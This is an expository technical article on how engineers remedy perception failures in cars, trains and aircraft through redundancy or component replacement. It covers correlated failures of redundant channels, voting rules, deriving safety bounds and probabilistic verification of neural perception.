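# Redundancy and component replacement as remedies for perception failures in safety-critical systems

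## Perception failures and the two ways to remedy them

A perception component is the part of a system that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "there is a person on the track". Driverless trains, cars that brake for pedestrians, and aircraft that warn their crews of forbidden taxiways all have one. Programs that mark suspicious areas on a mammogram do the same for the inside of the body. Many of these components contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than rules written by a programmer. All perception components sometimes make errors. When one makes them more often than the safety target of the whole system allows, engineers can replace it with a better one or add redundancy, which means further components that do the same task, so that one catches what another misses.

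Engineers have long used both remedies for pumps, valves and electronics, which wear out. But a perception component can give a wrong answer even when it is in perfect working order, and a second copy may then give the same wrong answer.

### One obstacle, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stopped car. Its camera records light. Its lidar sends out laser light and measures distance from what comes back, and its radar does much the same with radio waves but also measures the obstacle's speed. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of how these sensors go wrong, that a camera does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate depth from the geometry of the image. Software, usually a neural network, then goes through each frame (one camera image or one sweep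 of the lidar) and marks what it classifies as a vehicle. This produces a list of objects with their positions and speeds, which the planning software uses to calculate how hard to brake.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, work through exactly this case. The car should come to rest 5 metres behind the obstacle, and the deceleration it needs is

a = v² / (2s)

where v is the speed and s the distance left to the stopping point. With 112.5 metres left, gentle braking of 1 m/s² is enough. The brakes can deliver 8.

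In a missed detection, the component fails to report an obstacle that is there. The failure can arise at the sensor, where fog or dirt keeps the obstacle out of the data, or in recognition, where the network fails to mark an obstacle that is in the data. Either way, the obstacle is missing from the list and the car does not brake. A miss in a single frame is harmless, because the car can brake harder a moment later. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated how long misses can last before they cause a collision, using a model in which the car speeds up again during each gap in braking. Gaps that total less than 1.97 seconds over the whole approach cause no collision. One gap of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to an impact at 6 m/s, and beyond 3.57 seconds the impact can fall into the highest of four injury classes. Timing matters as well as length, since two gaps of about 2 seconds each, at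 less dangerous moments, also led to an impact at 6 m/s.

A false alarm is the opposite error, a report of an obstacle that is not there. Radar waves that bounce off several surfaces can produce a ghost target, and a network can label a harmless shape as a vehicle. The car then brakes hard on an empty road, and the driver behind may run into it. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on how to prove perception components reliable, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) count missed detections and false alarms among the errors that matter most for safety. Engineers can trade one for the other by moving the threshold at which a sensor reports a detection, so a low rate of one is little evidence of a reliable sensor unless the rate of the other is also known.

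The list can also give the wrong distance for a correctly identified obstacle. The geometric estimate may be off, vibration or heat may have moved a sensor out of calibration, or the clocks of two sensors may be out of sync. By the formula above, if the reported distance to the stopping point is a third too long, the car brakes with only three quarters of the force it needs and must brake harder later, if there is still room.

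### Broken parts, and working parts that give wrong answers

Car makers use two safety standards that cover different causes of such errors. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a laser diode that has lost power. It may appear as an error, which is a value that differs from the correct one, and the error may lead to a failure, in which the equipment stops behaving as its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as built but does not perform well enough. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarizes that standard's concerns as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. Such a weakness may stay hidden until a particular circumstance, which the standard calls a triggering condition, exposes it.

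A pedestrian's clothing can cause a perception failure. For the American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), engineers drove four recent cars at 40 km/h towards a dummy pedestrian crossing their path. They had inspected the cars beforehand, and a dealer had calibrated the sensors of one of them, a Honda Accord. By day, the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it did so in two of five runs. When the dummy wore a road worker's reflective outfit, the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of five night runs. Five runs are few, but nothing suggests that any part of the car was broken.

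A spare copy is a good remedy for a failed laser diode, since two diodes rarely fail at the same time. A second copy of the network would probably have done little for the Accord. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, and two copies behind the same windscreen receive nearly the same input. If the network is on the verge of detecting the pedestrian, a little noise or a slightly different angle can lead one copy to detect the pedestrian when the other doesn't. But nobody should rely on that when a whole kind of appearance is missing from the training data.

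Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They list a backup sensor among the remedies for defective sensor hardware, but rule one out for familiar objects that look unfamiliar, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter clothes when the network was trained on summer pictures. A network whose training categories did not include dogs cannot correctly classify a dog crossing the road, no matter how many copies of it run.

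The best-known case of identical copies failing together is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. These units measure the rocket's own attitude and movement rather than its surroundings, but the same logic applies to perception. The software in each unit failed to convert a number that did not fit the new format, and each unit shut itself down, as its specification required. Both stopped almost together, about 37 seconds after the main engine started, and the rocket veered off its path and broke up. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A backup can handle those, but it does not protect against a design error that both units share.

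Possenti and colleagues read ISO 26262 as counting a programming error as a fault, just like a dead diode. A spare can replace the diode, but every copy of the program contains the error. The boundary between the two car standards therefore doesn't quite separate the failures that spare copies can remedy from those they can't.

### The vocabulary

The terms below recur wherever engineers discuss redundancy.

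| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety bound | The highest rate or probability of dangerous error that a component may have if the whole system is to meet its safety target | A sign detector in an aircraft may overlook a No Entry sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations |
| Demand | One occasion on which the component must give the right answer | One person on the track ahead of a train |
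| Probability of failure on demand | The chance that the component fails on a randomly chosen demand | A detector that misses 3 of every 1,000 people on the track: 0.003 |
| Channel | One complete path from sensor to answer that could do the task alone | A radar with its own processor and its own obstacle list |
| Redundant set | Two or more channels or models that do the same task, with a rule that combines their answers | Two programs that read the same mammogram, with a recall if either marks it |
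| Voting rule | The rule that turns several answers into one | The car brakes if two of its three sensors report an obstacle |
| Failure correlation | The degree to which channels fail on the same demands; zero if they fail independently | Camera and lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, but the lidar misses one in ten of those that the camera misses |
| Common-cause failure | One cause that makes several channels fail together | Fog that weakens both the camera image and the lidar signal |

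The figure for the safety bound comes from Pai's study of a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Pai takes it from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft function. A probability of failure on demand is meaningful only if the demand is specified. Pai allows the network to miss the sign in 1 image out of 10, but allows the component as a whole to miss it in only 2 taxi operations out of 10,000.

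When errors are rare, the correlation between two sensors' errors roughly equals the chance that one sensor errs when the other has erred, as Berk and colleagues show for false alarms. In the camera and lidar example, the correlation is therefore only about 0.1, but the two sensors miss the same obstacle about a hundred times as often as independent sensors would.

### Forms of replacement and redundancy

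An engineer can replace a perception component by fitting a new sensor, such as a camera that works better in the dark. The engineer can also keep the sensor and either install a network of a different design or retrain the old design on additional examples, such as people in reflective clothing. Makers may change several of these at once, in which case outsiders cannot tell which change improved performance. AAA compared its four cars with the earlier versions it had tested in 2019. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the older versions avoided it in none of 16 runs and the newer ones in 12 of 20. The gain is large but very uneven, since the Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all five of its runs and the Chevrolet Malibu in only one.

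Redundancy can be added in software alone. An ensemble is a redundant set of trained models, usually with the same input. Several models are used because models that differ in design or training may err on different images. But if the models share a camera and low sun dazzles it, they all receive the same useless image.

Sensor fusion can help by combining data from several sensors, either before recognition (early fusion) or after recognition has been run separately on each sensor's data (late fusion). It is attractive because the sensors rely on different physics. Radar, for example, hardly depends on light and works well in bad weather, while cameras have difficulty with both poor light and bad weather. Berk and colleagues therefore expect only weak correlation between radar, camera and lidar, but they say this still needs to be studied.

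A result from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, suggests some caution about relying on a second sensor. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three cars with a dummy in black clothes that had reflective strips on the limbs and joints. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at all, while a Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one run. All three cars had cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the cars that did not slow down had both. How that car combined them is not public, and the second sensor's output may never have counted independently in the decision to brake.

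A system can also check several images before deciding. In Pai's aircraft, which taxis at up to 30 knots, the camera system must detect the sign from as far as 85 metres away so that the pilot has three seconds to react and can still stop. That leaves time for twelve images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The twelve results are correlated, because successive images show almost the same scene and whatever hides the sign in one tends to hide it in the next. Pai concedes this and uses a simple model, which treats the results as independent, only to set the requirement. Under that model, a network that misses the sign in one image in ten would fail to confirm it about once in 20,000 approaches, well within the bound. Pai holds that engineers must still verify the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. The twelve images also come through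 a single channel, which a loose cable can disable.

The voting rule determines which kind of error a redundant set of sensors reduces. If any one of three sensors can trigger the brakes, the car misses an obstacle only when all three sensors miss it, but it also brakes for every false alarm. If all three must agree, the car rarely brakes for a false alarm, but a single miss prevents it from braking for a real obstacle. If two of the three must agree, the car misses an obstacle only when at least two sensors miss it, and brakes unnecessarily only when at least two raise a false alarm in the same place.

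Redundancy also has drawbacks during operation. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) lists extra computing and the work of synchronizing parallel paths. Possenti and colleagues add that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without revealing which sensor it is, so the system keeps working with less redundancy than its owners think it has. Finding the faulty sensor requires a separate diagnostic system.

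### Why the change needs its own evidence

A new component has no record, and its predecessor's record is for different equipment. Even an unchanged component's record may no longer apply when its use changes. Ariane 5's inertial unit was practically the same as Ariane 4's, but nobody had tested it on the new rocket's trajectory. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in treating earlier use as validation. Test results, too, may not apply under different conditions. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the CR-V that did not respond to the reflective strips had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's regular night-time tests, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers.

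The evidence for a redundant set has a different gap. Each channel may have years of good service, but separate records don't show how often the channels fail together. Measuring that requires data on how the channels performed under the same demands.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Engineers can use a mathematical model to calculate whether a set of channels meets its bound, given how often each channel fails and how strongly the failures correlate, but somebody has to measure whether those assumptions hold. Laboratory and proving-ground experiments can establish whether a component detects a given object in given conditions, and whether two components miss the same objects. Engineers can repeat these experiments, but, as Berk and colleagues observe, they have to know beforehand which conditions matter. Simulation covers far more kilometres for the same money but has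 the same weakness, and engineers must also prove that simulated conditions, such as rain, affect a sensor as real ones do.

Statistical testing on a representative sample of demands can estimate how often a component fails in its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which its makers intend it. Test drives in ordinary traffic come closest to such a sample. They take many hours when the bound on the failure rate is low, and they need ground truth, the correct answer against which to score each output. Getting it often requires better reference sensors and people who label the data by hand. Medicine can also use clinical trials to test whether patients fare better under the new arrangement than under the old one, with random assignment making the comparison fair.

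Other evidence is available only after the change is in service. An accident investigation can reconstruct how a failure happened, as the Ariane board did from the memory of the recovered units, but one accident is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Fleet records provide rates and can show whether harm fell in actual use. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. The records showed no difference on unlit roads at night, and they could not show whether the sensor, the network or the braking rule was responsible.

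## Calculating the safety bound from a system-level target

To judge whether a perception component needs a remedy, an engineer must compare its errors with a safety bound. Targets for whole vehicles, trains or aircraft usually limit harm per kilometre, hour or journey, whereas a perception component fails on individual demands. To derive the bound from the target, the engineer must know how often demands arise.

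### From collisions per kilometre to misses per obstacle

Vaicenavicius and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work through the conversion for a car that must brake for obstacles:

expected collisions per km = expected obstacles per km × chance of failing to stop for an obstacle

In their example, the car may have at most one collision per 100,000 km and meets one obstacle per 100 km, so it may fail to stop for at most one obstacle in 1,000. A stricter target tightens the bound in proportion. For a hypothetical target of one collision per 10 million km (10⁻⁷ per km) and the same 0.01 obstacles per km, the bound is 10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, or one missed obstacle in 100,000.

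This calculation assumes that perception failures cause all of the permitted collisions. If brake failures and planning errors already account for half of them, the perception component may miss only one obstacle in 200,000.

The formula separates how often obstacles appear from how often the component misses them, so a manufacturer that replaces the camera has to measure the miss rate again but can keep the obstacle count. But an error in that count matters as much as an error in the miss rate. If obstacles are three times as common as assumed, a component that exactly meets its bound will cause three times the permitted collisions.

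The target for driverless trains is disputed. Railway signalling equipment at the strictest safety level must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Some argue that obstacle detection should meet the same target, since a software error could affect every train in the fleet. Others argue that it should be measured against human drivers, who sometimes overlook people on the track and often see them too late for the train to stop.

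Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a train meets one person on the track per 1,000 hours and that drivers miss one such person in 100. The signalling target then allows one miss in 100,000, while parity with drivers allows one in 100. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has 100 times the miss rate allowed by the signalling target, but a tenth of the drivers' rate. Testing cannot settle whether it needs replacing, because the two sides disagree about how much risk a railway may impose.

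### Several looks at one obstacle

A car usually has more than one chance to detect an obstacle. Suppose it makes five attempts before it is too late to brake, each attempt misses 10 per cent of obstacles, and one detection is enough. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing an obstacle on all five attempts is 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵, which just meets the hypothetical bound. If every attempt misses the same obstacles, the probability remains 0.1, which is 10,000 times the bound.

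Even slight dependence between misses can violate the bound. Suppose the network never recognizes one obstacle in 1,000, and its misses of all the others are independent from one look to the next. The network can still miss 10 per cent of obstacles per look overall, so tests on single images would not show the problem. But the car misses about one obstacle in 1,000 in all of its looks, a hundred times more than the bound allows.

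Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the two extremes to construct a sufficient and a necessary condition. The sufficient condition uses only the look with the lowest miss rate. A car cannot miss an obstacle at all five looks more often than it misses it at that one, so if that miss rate meets the bound, the car meets the target however the misses depend on each other. The necessary condition uses the product of the five miss rates, which would be the probability of missing the obstacle at all five looks if the misses were independent. Misses in successive images of one object tend to occur together, so the true probability is normally at least as high as the product. If the product exceeds the bound, the component cannot meet the target.

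A component that fails the necessary condition needs a remedy, and testing it further in its present form wastes money. One that fails only the sufficient condition may still be good enough. In the five-look example, the component just passes the necessary condition and fails the sufficient one by a factor of 10,000. Only data on how often the looks fail together can narrow that gap. Several channels that watch the same road need the same kind of data.

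### Following the vehicle through the approach

The multiplication above treats the approach as a fixed series of detection attempts. In a real approach, the chance of detection rises as the car gets closer, and each detection makes the car brake, which changes what the camera records next. Closed-loop verification models this full loop from sensor to brakes and back. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a car approaching a stationary obstacle.

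The first step is to divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 metres wide, and use test images to measure how often the network detects the obstacle in each bin. Because the images are a limited sample, the calculation replaces each measured rate with a confidence interval, a range that contains the true rate with a chosen confidence. All the intervals have to be right at once, so each needs a higher confidence than the overall result. With 20 bins and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval needs 99.75 per cent.

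A confidence interval for a bin's average detection probability is still too narrow, since the network may detect the obstacle more often at the near end of the bin than at the far end. The researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data, use it to estimate how much the detection probability changes across the bin, and widen the interval by that amount on both sides. Wide bins contain more images, which narrows the confidence interval, but their intervals then need more widening.

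The intervals go into a Markov model, which lists states (combinations of distance and speed) and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. If the network detects the obstacle, the controller may brake lightly or fully, depending on distance and speed. If it doesn't, the car keeps its speed. A program called a model checker works through the possible paths and computes the highest and lowest probabilities that the car comes within 5 metres of the obstacle.

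In a simplified example, the car gets one look from far away and one from nearby, and either detection is enough to stop it. Based on the data, the chance of a miss is between 40 and 60 per cent for the far look and between 10 and 30 per cent for the near one. The chance of a collision is then between 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 per cent and 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 per cent, and an engineer who has to prove safety must use the upper bound.

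To check their predictions, Cleaveland and colleagues used a driving simulator and YOLO11, a widely used detection network. They drove towards a parked red Toyota 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, which gave 181,000 data points on detection at different distances. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 m/s and braked automatically. It crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true collision chance between 62 and 70 per cent. No maker would accept a crash rate this high, but frequent crashes are easy to count, which makes them useful for testing the predictions. The predicted range contained the true value at every bin width. An older method, which uses the measured detection rates without intervals around them, never produced a range that contained it.

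The experiment supports the method for only one obstacle in one simulator. The Markov model also samples each detection independently, with a probability that depends only on the current state. If the network never recognizes a certain kind of vehicle, the model spreads those misses over all vehicles as if they were random, and the calculated risk is too low. Confidence intervals do not correct this because they account only for the uncertainty due to sample size.

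### Different conditions, different risks

A single miss rate for the whole operating domain can also mislead by hiding differences between conditions. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, uses pictures of a taxiway to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A controller steers by those estimates. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated the test images by lighting. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images and 53.87 per cent of dark ones.

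They built one Markov model for each kind of light and joined the models in different orders, with 20 time steps in each. An error meant the aircraft was more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. The table gives the worst-case probability of an error when the aircraft has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting near the centreline and pointing roughly along it.

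| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times the true figure for a bright taxiway and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. It would also change with the mix of images in the test set, even if the network stayed the same. Watson and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the absolute probabilities, because their model reduces the aircraft's position to five bands and its heading to three. However, the difference between bright and dark taxiways seems much too large for this simplification to explain.

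They also derive a limit for journeys where nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. If the probability of an error in any one period is at most ε, whatever the conditions, then the probability over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light, they proved ε = 0.01 from suitable starting positions. With that value, the limit over 100 periods is about 63 per cent, though the true risk may be lower.

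### Bounding the size of an error

TaxiNet's errors vary in size, so counting only right and wrong answers loses information. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead derives error limits from recorded data. For example, an engineer notes the largest error in each of 99 recorded runs and sorts the values. The largest error in a new run will exceed the 95th smallest value with a probability of at most 5 per cent, provided that the new run comes from the same conditions as the others.

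If a camera is accurate at low speed and blurred at high speed, a single error limit for all situations is looser than necessary at low speed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the vehicle's possible states into regions and calculates a separate limit for each. A search program chooses the regions' borders and how to divide the permitted 5 per cent among them. The researchers then compute every state that the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the limits. If none of those states is unsafe, a run is safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

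The method was tested on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than those computed with limits that vary only over time. This matters because an oversized set may include a crash that the real car could never have, and engineers would then reject a sound component.

The method needs more recorded runs when the bound is lower. To guarantee that at most one run in 100,000 exceeds a limit, it needs at least 99,999 runs before it can give any finite limit. The runs must also come from the same controller. A new braking rule takes the car through different states, so engineers have to record new runs even if they have not changed the perception component.

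### Carrying a result into new conditions

These guarantees hold for the conditions in which the data was collected. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a guarantee still holds in a new environment. The method uses fresh data from that environment to calculate the probability that the error rates there lie within the original model's intervals.

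In a simulation, a vehicle had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four data sets from unchanged conditions. In ten environments with a constant offset in the estimates, it was 0, and the vehicle's success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent. The probability separated the two groups perfectly, but the researchers left out smaller offsets because they could not establish whether those lay outside the model. The probability is also a median over all states, so nearly half of the states could fit the model worse than that, including those just before a collision.

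In the same study, the guarantee depended heavily on the size of the bins. With squares of side 1.0, the model checker could guarantee a success probability of only 3.6 per cent. With squares half as wide, it guaranteed 99.98 per cent for the same vehicle and perception. Like a failed sufficient condition, a low guarantee from a coarse model does not show that the system is unsafe, so it is not by itself a reason to replace anything. Finer bins take more computing time, however, and Peper and colleagues name scale as the most obvious limitation of their method. Their vehicle's state had two dimensions, while a car in traffic has to keep track of many other road users.

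### Other ways to meet the target

When a component misses its bound, engineers can change the task instead of the component. One way is to narrow the operating domain. TaxiNet's figures suggest allowing it only in bright light, and Watson and colleagues calculated the effect of a similar restriction on a model racing car with lidar. Their upper bound on the probability of an error was 74 per cent per segment on tracks with any mixture of left turns, right turns and straights, and 13 per cent on tracks without left turns. That is still far too high for a real vehicle, but the restriction required no change to the network. Engineers can also keep obstacles away, for instance by fencing a railway line. If the car in the invented example met only one obstacle per 1,000 km, it could miss one in 10,000 and still meet its target.

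A lower speed gives the component more looks. In the braking example of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, the number of looks is

k = ⌊rf / v⌋

where r is the length of road on which the looks take place, f the number of looks per second and v the speed; the brackets mean rounding down. With 50 metres of road and two looks per second, a car gets five looks at 20 m/s and ten at 10 m/s. Its braking distance also shrinks, from 25 metres to about 6 at a deceleration of 8 m/s², which leaves more road for looking. If the misses were independent, ten looks that each miss 10 per cent would bring the probability of missing an obstacle down to 10⁻¹⁰. But if the network never recognizes one obstacle in 1,000, the probability remains at about 0.001 however slowly the car approaches, and the only gain is a softer impact.

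The third possibility is a decision rule that tolerates some misperception. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) start with a model of TaxiNet's controller and the aircraft's motion that leaves out the network. They allow the network to output anything and compute which outputs keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

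Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and points further right. In the simplest version of the model, with three bands for position and three for heading, the network has nine possible answers. Three are safe because they make the controller turn left. These are the correct answer, one that places the aircraft in the middle but pointing right, and one that places it on the right but pointing straight ahead. A test that counts every wrong answer would therefore overstate the danger, and a component that looks too inaccurate on such a test may meet a bound that counts only the harmful errors. An engineer can also use the analysis to redesign the controller so that more wrong answers lead to a safe command.

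Păsăreanu and colleagues also turn their conditions into a monitor that watches the network's outputs during operation and catches any sequence that could lead the aircraft off the taxiway. In their model, the monitored aircraft never reached an unsafe state. This guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft's motion, which assumes that an aircraft steering straight ahead never drifts. The monitor also intervenes more often than is desirable. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images from an industrial partner, they found that the probability of at least one intervention approached 1 as the journey got longer, for both a more accurate and a less accurate version of the network. The aircraft therefore needs a safe response, such as stopping, when the monitor intervenes.

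### Driving models without a separate perception output

In an end-to-end driving model, a single network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. It does not have to produce a list of objects that engineers could compare with ground truth. The basic formula still works because it requires only the rate at which the car fails to stop for obstacles, but the resulting bound applies to the driving model as a whole. If the car misses the bound, engineers cannot determine from the calculation whether the network failed to recognize the obstacle or recognized it and output the wrong command.

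End-to-end models weaken the closed-loop methods more, because those methods need a known controller that can be specified separately from the perception component, and an end-to-end model has its controller inside the network. Engineers could treat the braking command as the output and count how often the network brakes in each bin. But if the network retains information from earlier images, its command depends on more than the current distance and speed, and a Markov model with only those states is wrong. Some end-to-end networks also produce an object list that engineers can inspect, but a correct list is weak evidence of safe driving unless the commands depend on it.

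Replacement affects the entire driving model, including behaviour unrelated to the failure. An independent obstacle detector with its own access to the brakes is easier to assess, because engineers can score its output and calculate its safety bound.

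## Probability models of redundant channels

Two detectors that each miss too many obstacles to meet a safety bound may meet it together. The improvement depends on how often both miss the same obstacle.

### Two channels and one obstacle

Suppose channels A and B watch the same road, each misses an obstacle with probability p, and the car brakes if either reports one. For any obstacle there are four possible outcomes: both channels miss it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) explain in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, three probabilities describe such a pair completely. They are A's probability of failure, B's, and the probability p_AB that both fail on the same demand. If the channels fail independently,

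p_AB = p × p = p²

If they don't, the correlation between their misses is

ρ = (p_AB − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and solving for p_AB gives

p_AB = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

The approximation is good when p is small. The table shows the formula's results for two channels with p = 10⁻⁴ that encounter 100 million obstacles.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Probability of a joint miss |
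|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,999 | 9,999 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 101 | 9,899 | 9,899 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.6 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | about 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each channel misses 10,000 obstacles in every row, so its miss count alone doesn't show whether the pair is far better than a single channel or hardly better. Against a hypothetical bound of one miss in 100,000 obstacles, the pair's miss rate is one tenth of the bound at a correlation of 0.01 and six times the bound at 0.6.

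The correlation term ρp exceeds the independent term p² when ρ is larger than p. With p = 10⁻⁴, a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the probability of a joint miss. Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the channels. If engineers cut each channel's miss probability by a factor of ten, joint misses become 100 times rarer under independence, but only about ten times rarer if the correlation stays at 0.01.

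Independence is easier to justify for some pairs of failures than for others. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, separates hardware from software failures in a pair of channels that can each shut down a plant. The pair can fail because both sets of hardware fail, because both programs fail, or because one channel's hardware and the other's software fail. Popov accepts that one can argue for independence wherever hardware is involved, but calls it not credible for two programs, even if separate teams wrote them. Suppose each channel's hardware fails on one demand in 100,000 and its software on one in 10,000, with a correlation of 0.01 between the software failures. The combinations that involve hardware then have a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, against 10⁻⁶ for both programs failing, so better hardware would make almost no difference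 to the pair's reliability.

### Voting rules

A two-channel system that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle also brakes on either channel's false alarms. Three channels allow more ways to balance missed obstacles against false alarms. Let p be the probability that a channel misses an obstacle and q the probability that it raises a false alarm on a given stretch of empty road. If the channels fail independently, the probabilities of these errors for the whole set are as follows.

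| Voting rule | Missed obstacle | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any channel can trigger the brakes | p³ | about 3q |
| A majority must agree | about 3p² | about 3q² |
| All three must agree | about 3p | q³ |

The majority row has a factor of 3 because any of three pairs can outvote the remaining channel. The next table sets p and q to one in 1,000 and gives the errors per million obstacles or stretches of road. Its last two columns assume that one in ten of a channel's errors has a common cause that makes all three channels err together.

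| Voting rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, common cause | False alarms, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any channel | 0.001 | 2,997 | 100 | 2,798 |
| Majority | 3 | 3 | 102 | 102 |
| All three | 2,997 | 0.001 | 2,798 | 100 |

If the channels fail independently, the any-channel rule produces 3,000 times fewer misses than the majority rule. With the common cause, this advantage shrinks to about 2 per cent, because no voting rule helps when all three channels are wrong. The any-channel rule still produces 27 times as many false alarms as the majority rule. The case for letting any one sensor trigger the brakes therefore depends heavily on the channels failing independently.

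A car also has far more opportunities for false alarms than for misses. Suppose it meets one obstacle per 100 km and each 10 metres of empty road is one opportunity for a false alarm. With the independent figures, the any-channel rule then makes the car brake needlessly about 30 times per 100 km, and the majority rule about once in 3,300 km. *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* gives the same factor of three for the any-channel rule. It is a report in the journal Driving Vision News on a 2025 talk by the head of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

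Engineers often abbreviate voting rules to "N out of M", but they use the phrase in conflicting senses. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) call a nuclear protection system "one-out-of-two" because a request from either channel shuts down the reactor. Other engineers count the failures that disable a system, so their one-out-of-two system fails as soon as one channel does, because both channels must agree before it acts. "Two out of three" means a majority in both senses, so the misunderstanding may go unnoticed until somebody changes the number of channels. The label also depends on what the channels vote for. If one vote out of two is enough to declare the road clear, it takes two votes to brake. A specification should therefore state how many reports of an obstacle trigger the brakes.

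### Why separately built channels fail together

A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain that software still has a probability of failure because nobody knows which demand will come next. Each program has a fixed set of demands on which it fails, and its probability of failure is the probability that the next demand belongs to that set. For two programs, p_AB is the probability that the next demand belongs to both sets.

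Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, why the sets should be expected to overlap. They imagined all the versions that programmers might write to the same specification. For each demand x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these versions that fail on it, which is a measure of how hard the demand is. If an engineer picks two versions at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands, with E for the average and Var for the variance, gives

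p = E[θ]

p_AB = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

This variance is positive unless all demands are equally hard. When it is positive, the probability that two versions fail together is on average greater than p², even if their programmers never communicated.

Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is a person in dark clothes on an unlit road, whom 10 per cent of all versions miss, and no version misses anything else. A randomly chosen version then misses 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all obstacles. Two randomly chosen versions both miss 0.001 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁵ of them, which is a thousand times the 10⁻⁸ expected if they failed independently and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. If one version has missed an obstacle, the obstacle must be one of these people, so the other version's chance of missing it is 10 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

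Adding versions can increase the chance of missing an obstacle under majority voting. If 60 per cent of versions miss a certain kind of obstacle, a majority of three randomly chosen versions will miss it with a probability of 65 per cent, and a majority of five with 68 per cent. With very many versions, the vote will miss nearly every obstacle that more than half of them miss. Under the any-channel rule, three versions would miss the kind of obstacle in this example only 22 per cent of the time.

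Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe a set of versions. It can describe two channels with known failure rates, but for three it leaves out how often all of them fail at once. If each pair among three channels fails together on one demand in a million, the pairs may fail on three different demands, with the remaining channel correct each time, or all three channels may fail on the same demand. The correlations are identical in both cases, but under the any-channel rule the first set never misses an obstacle and the second misses one in a million.

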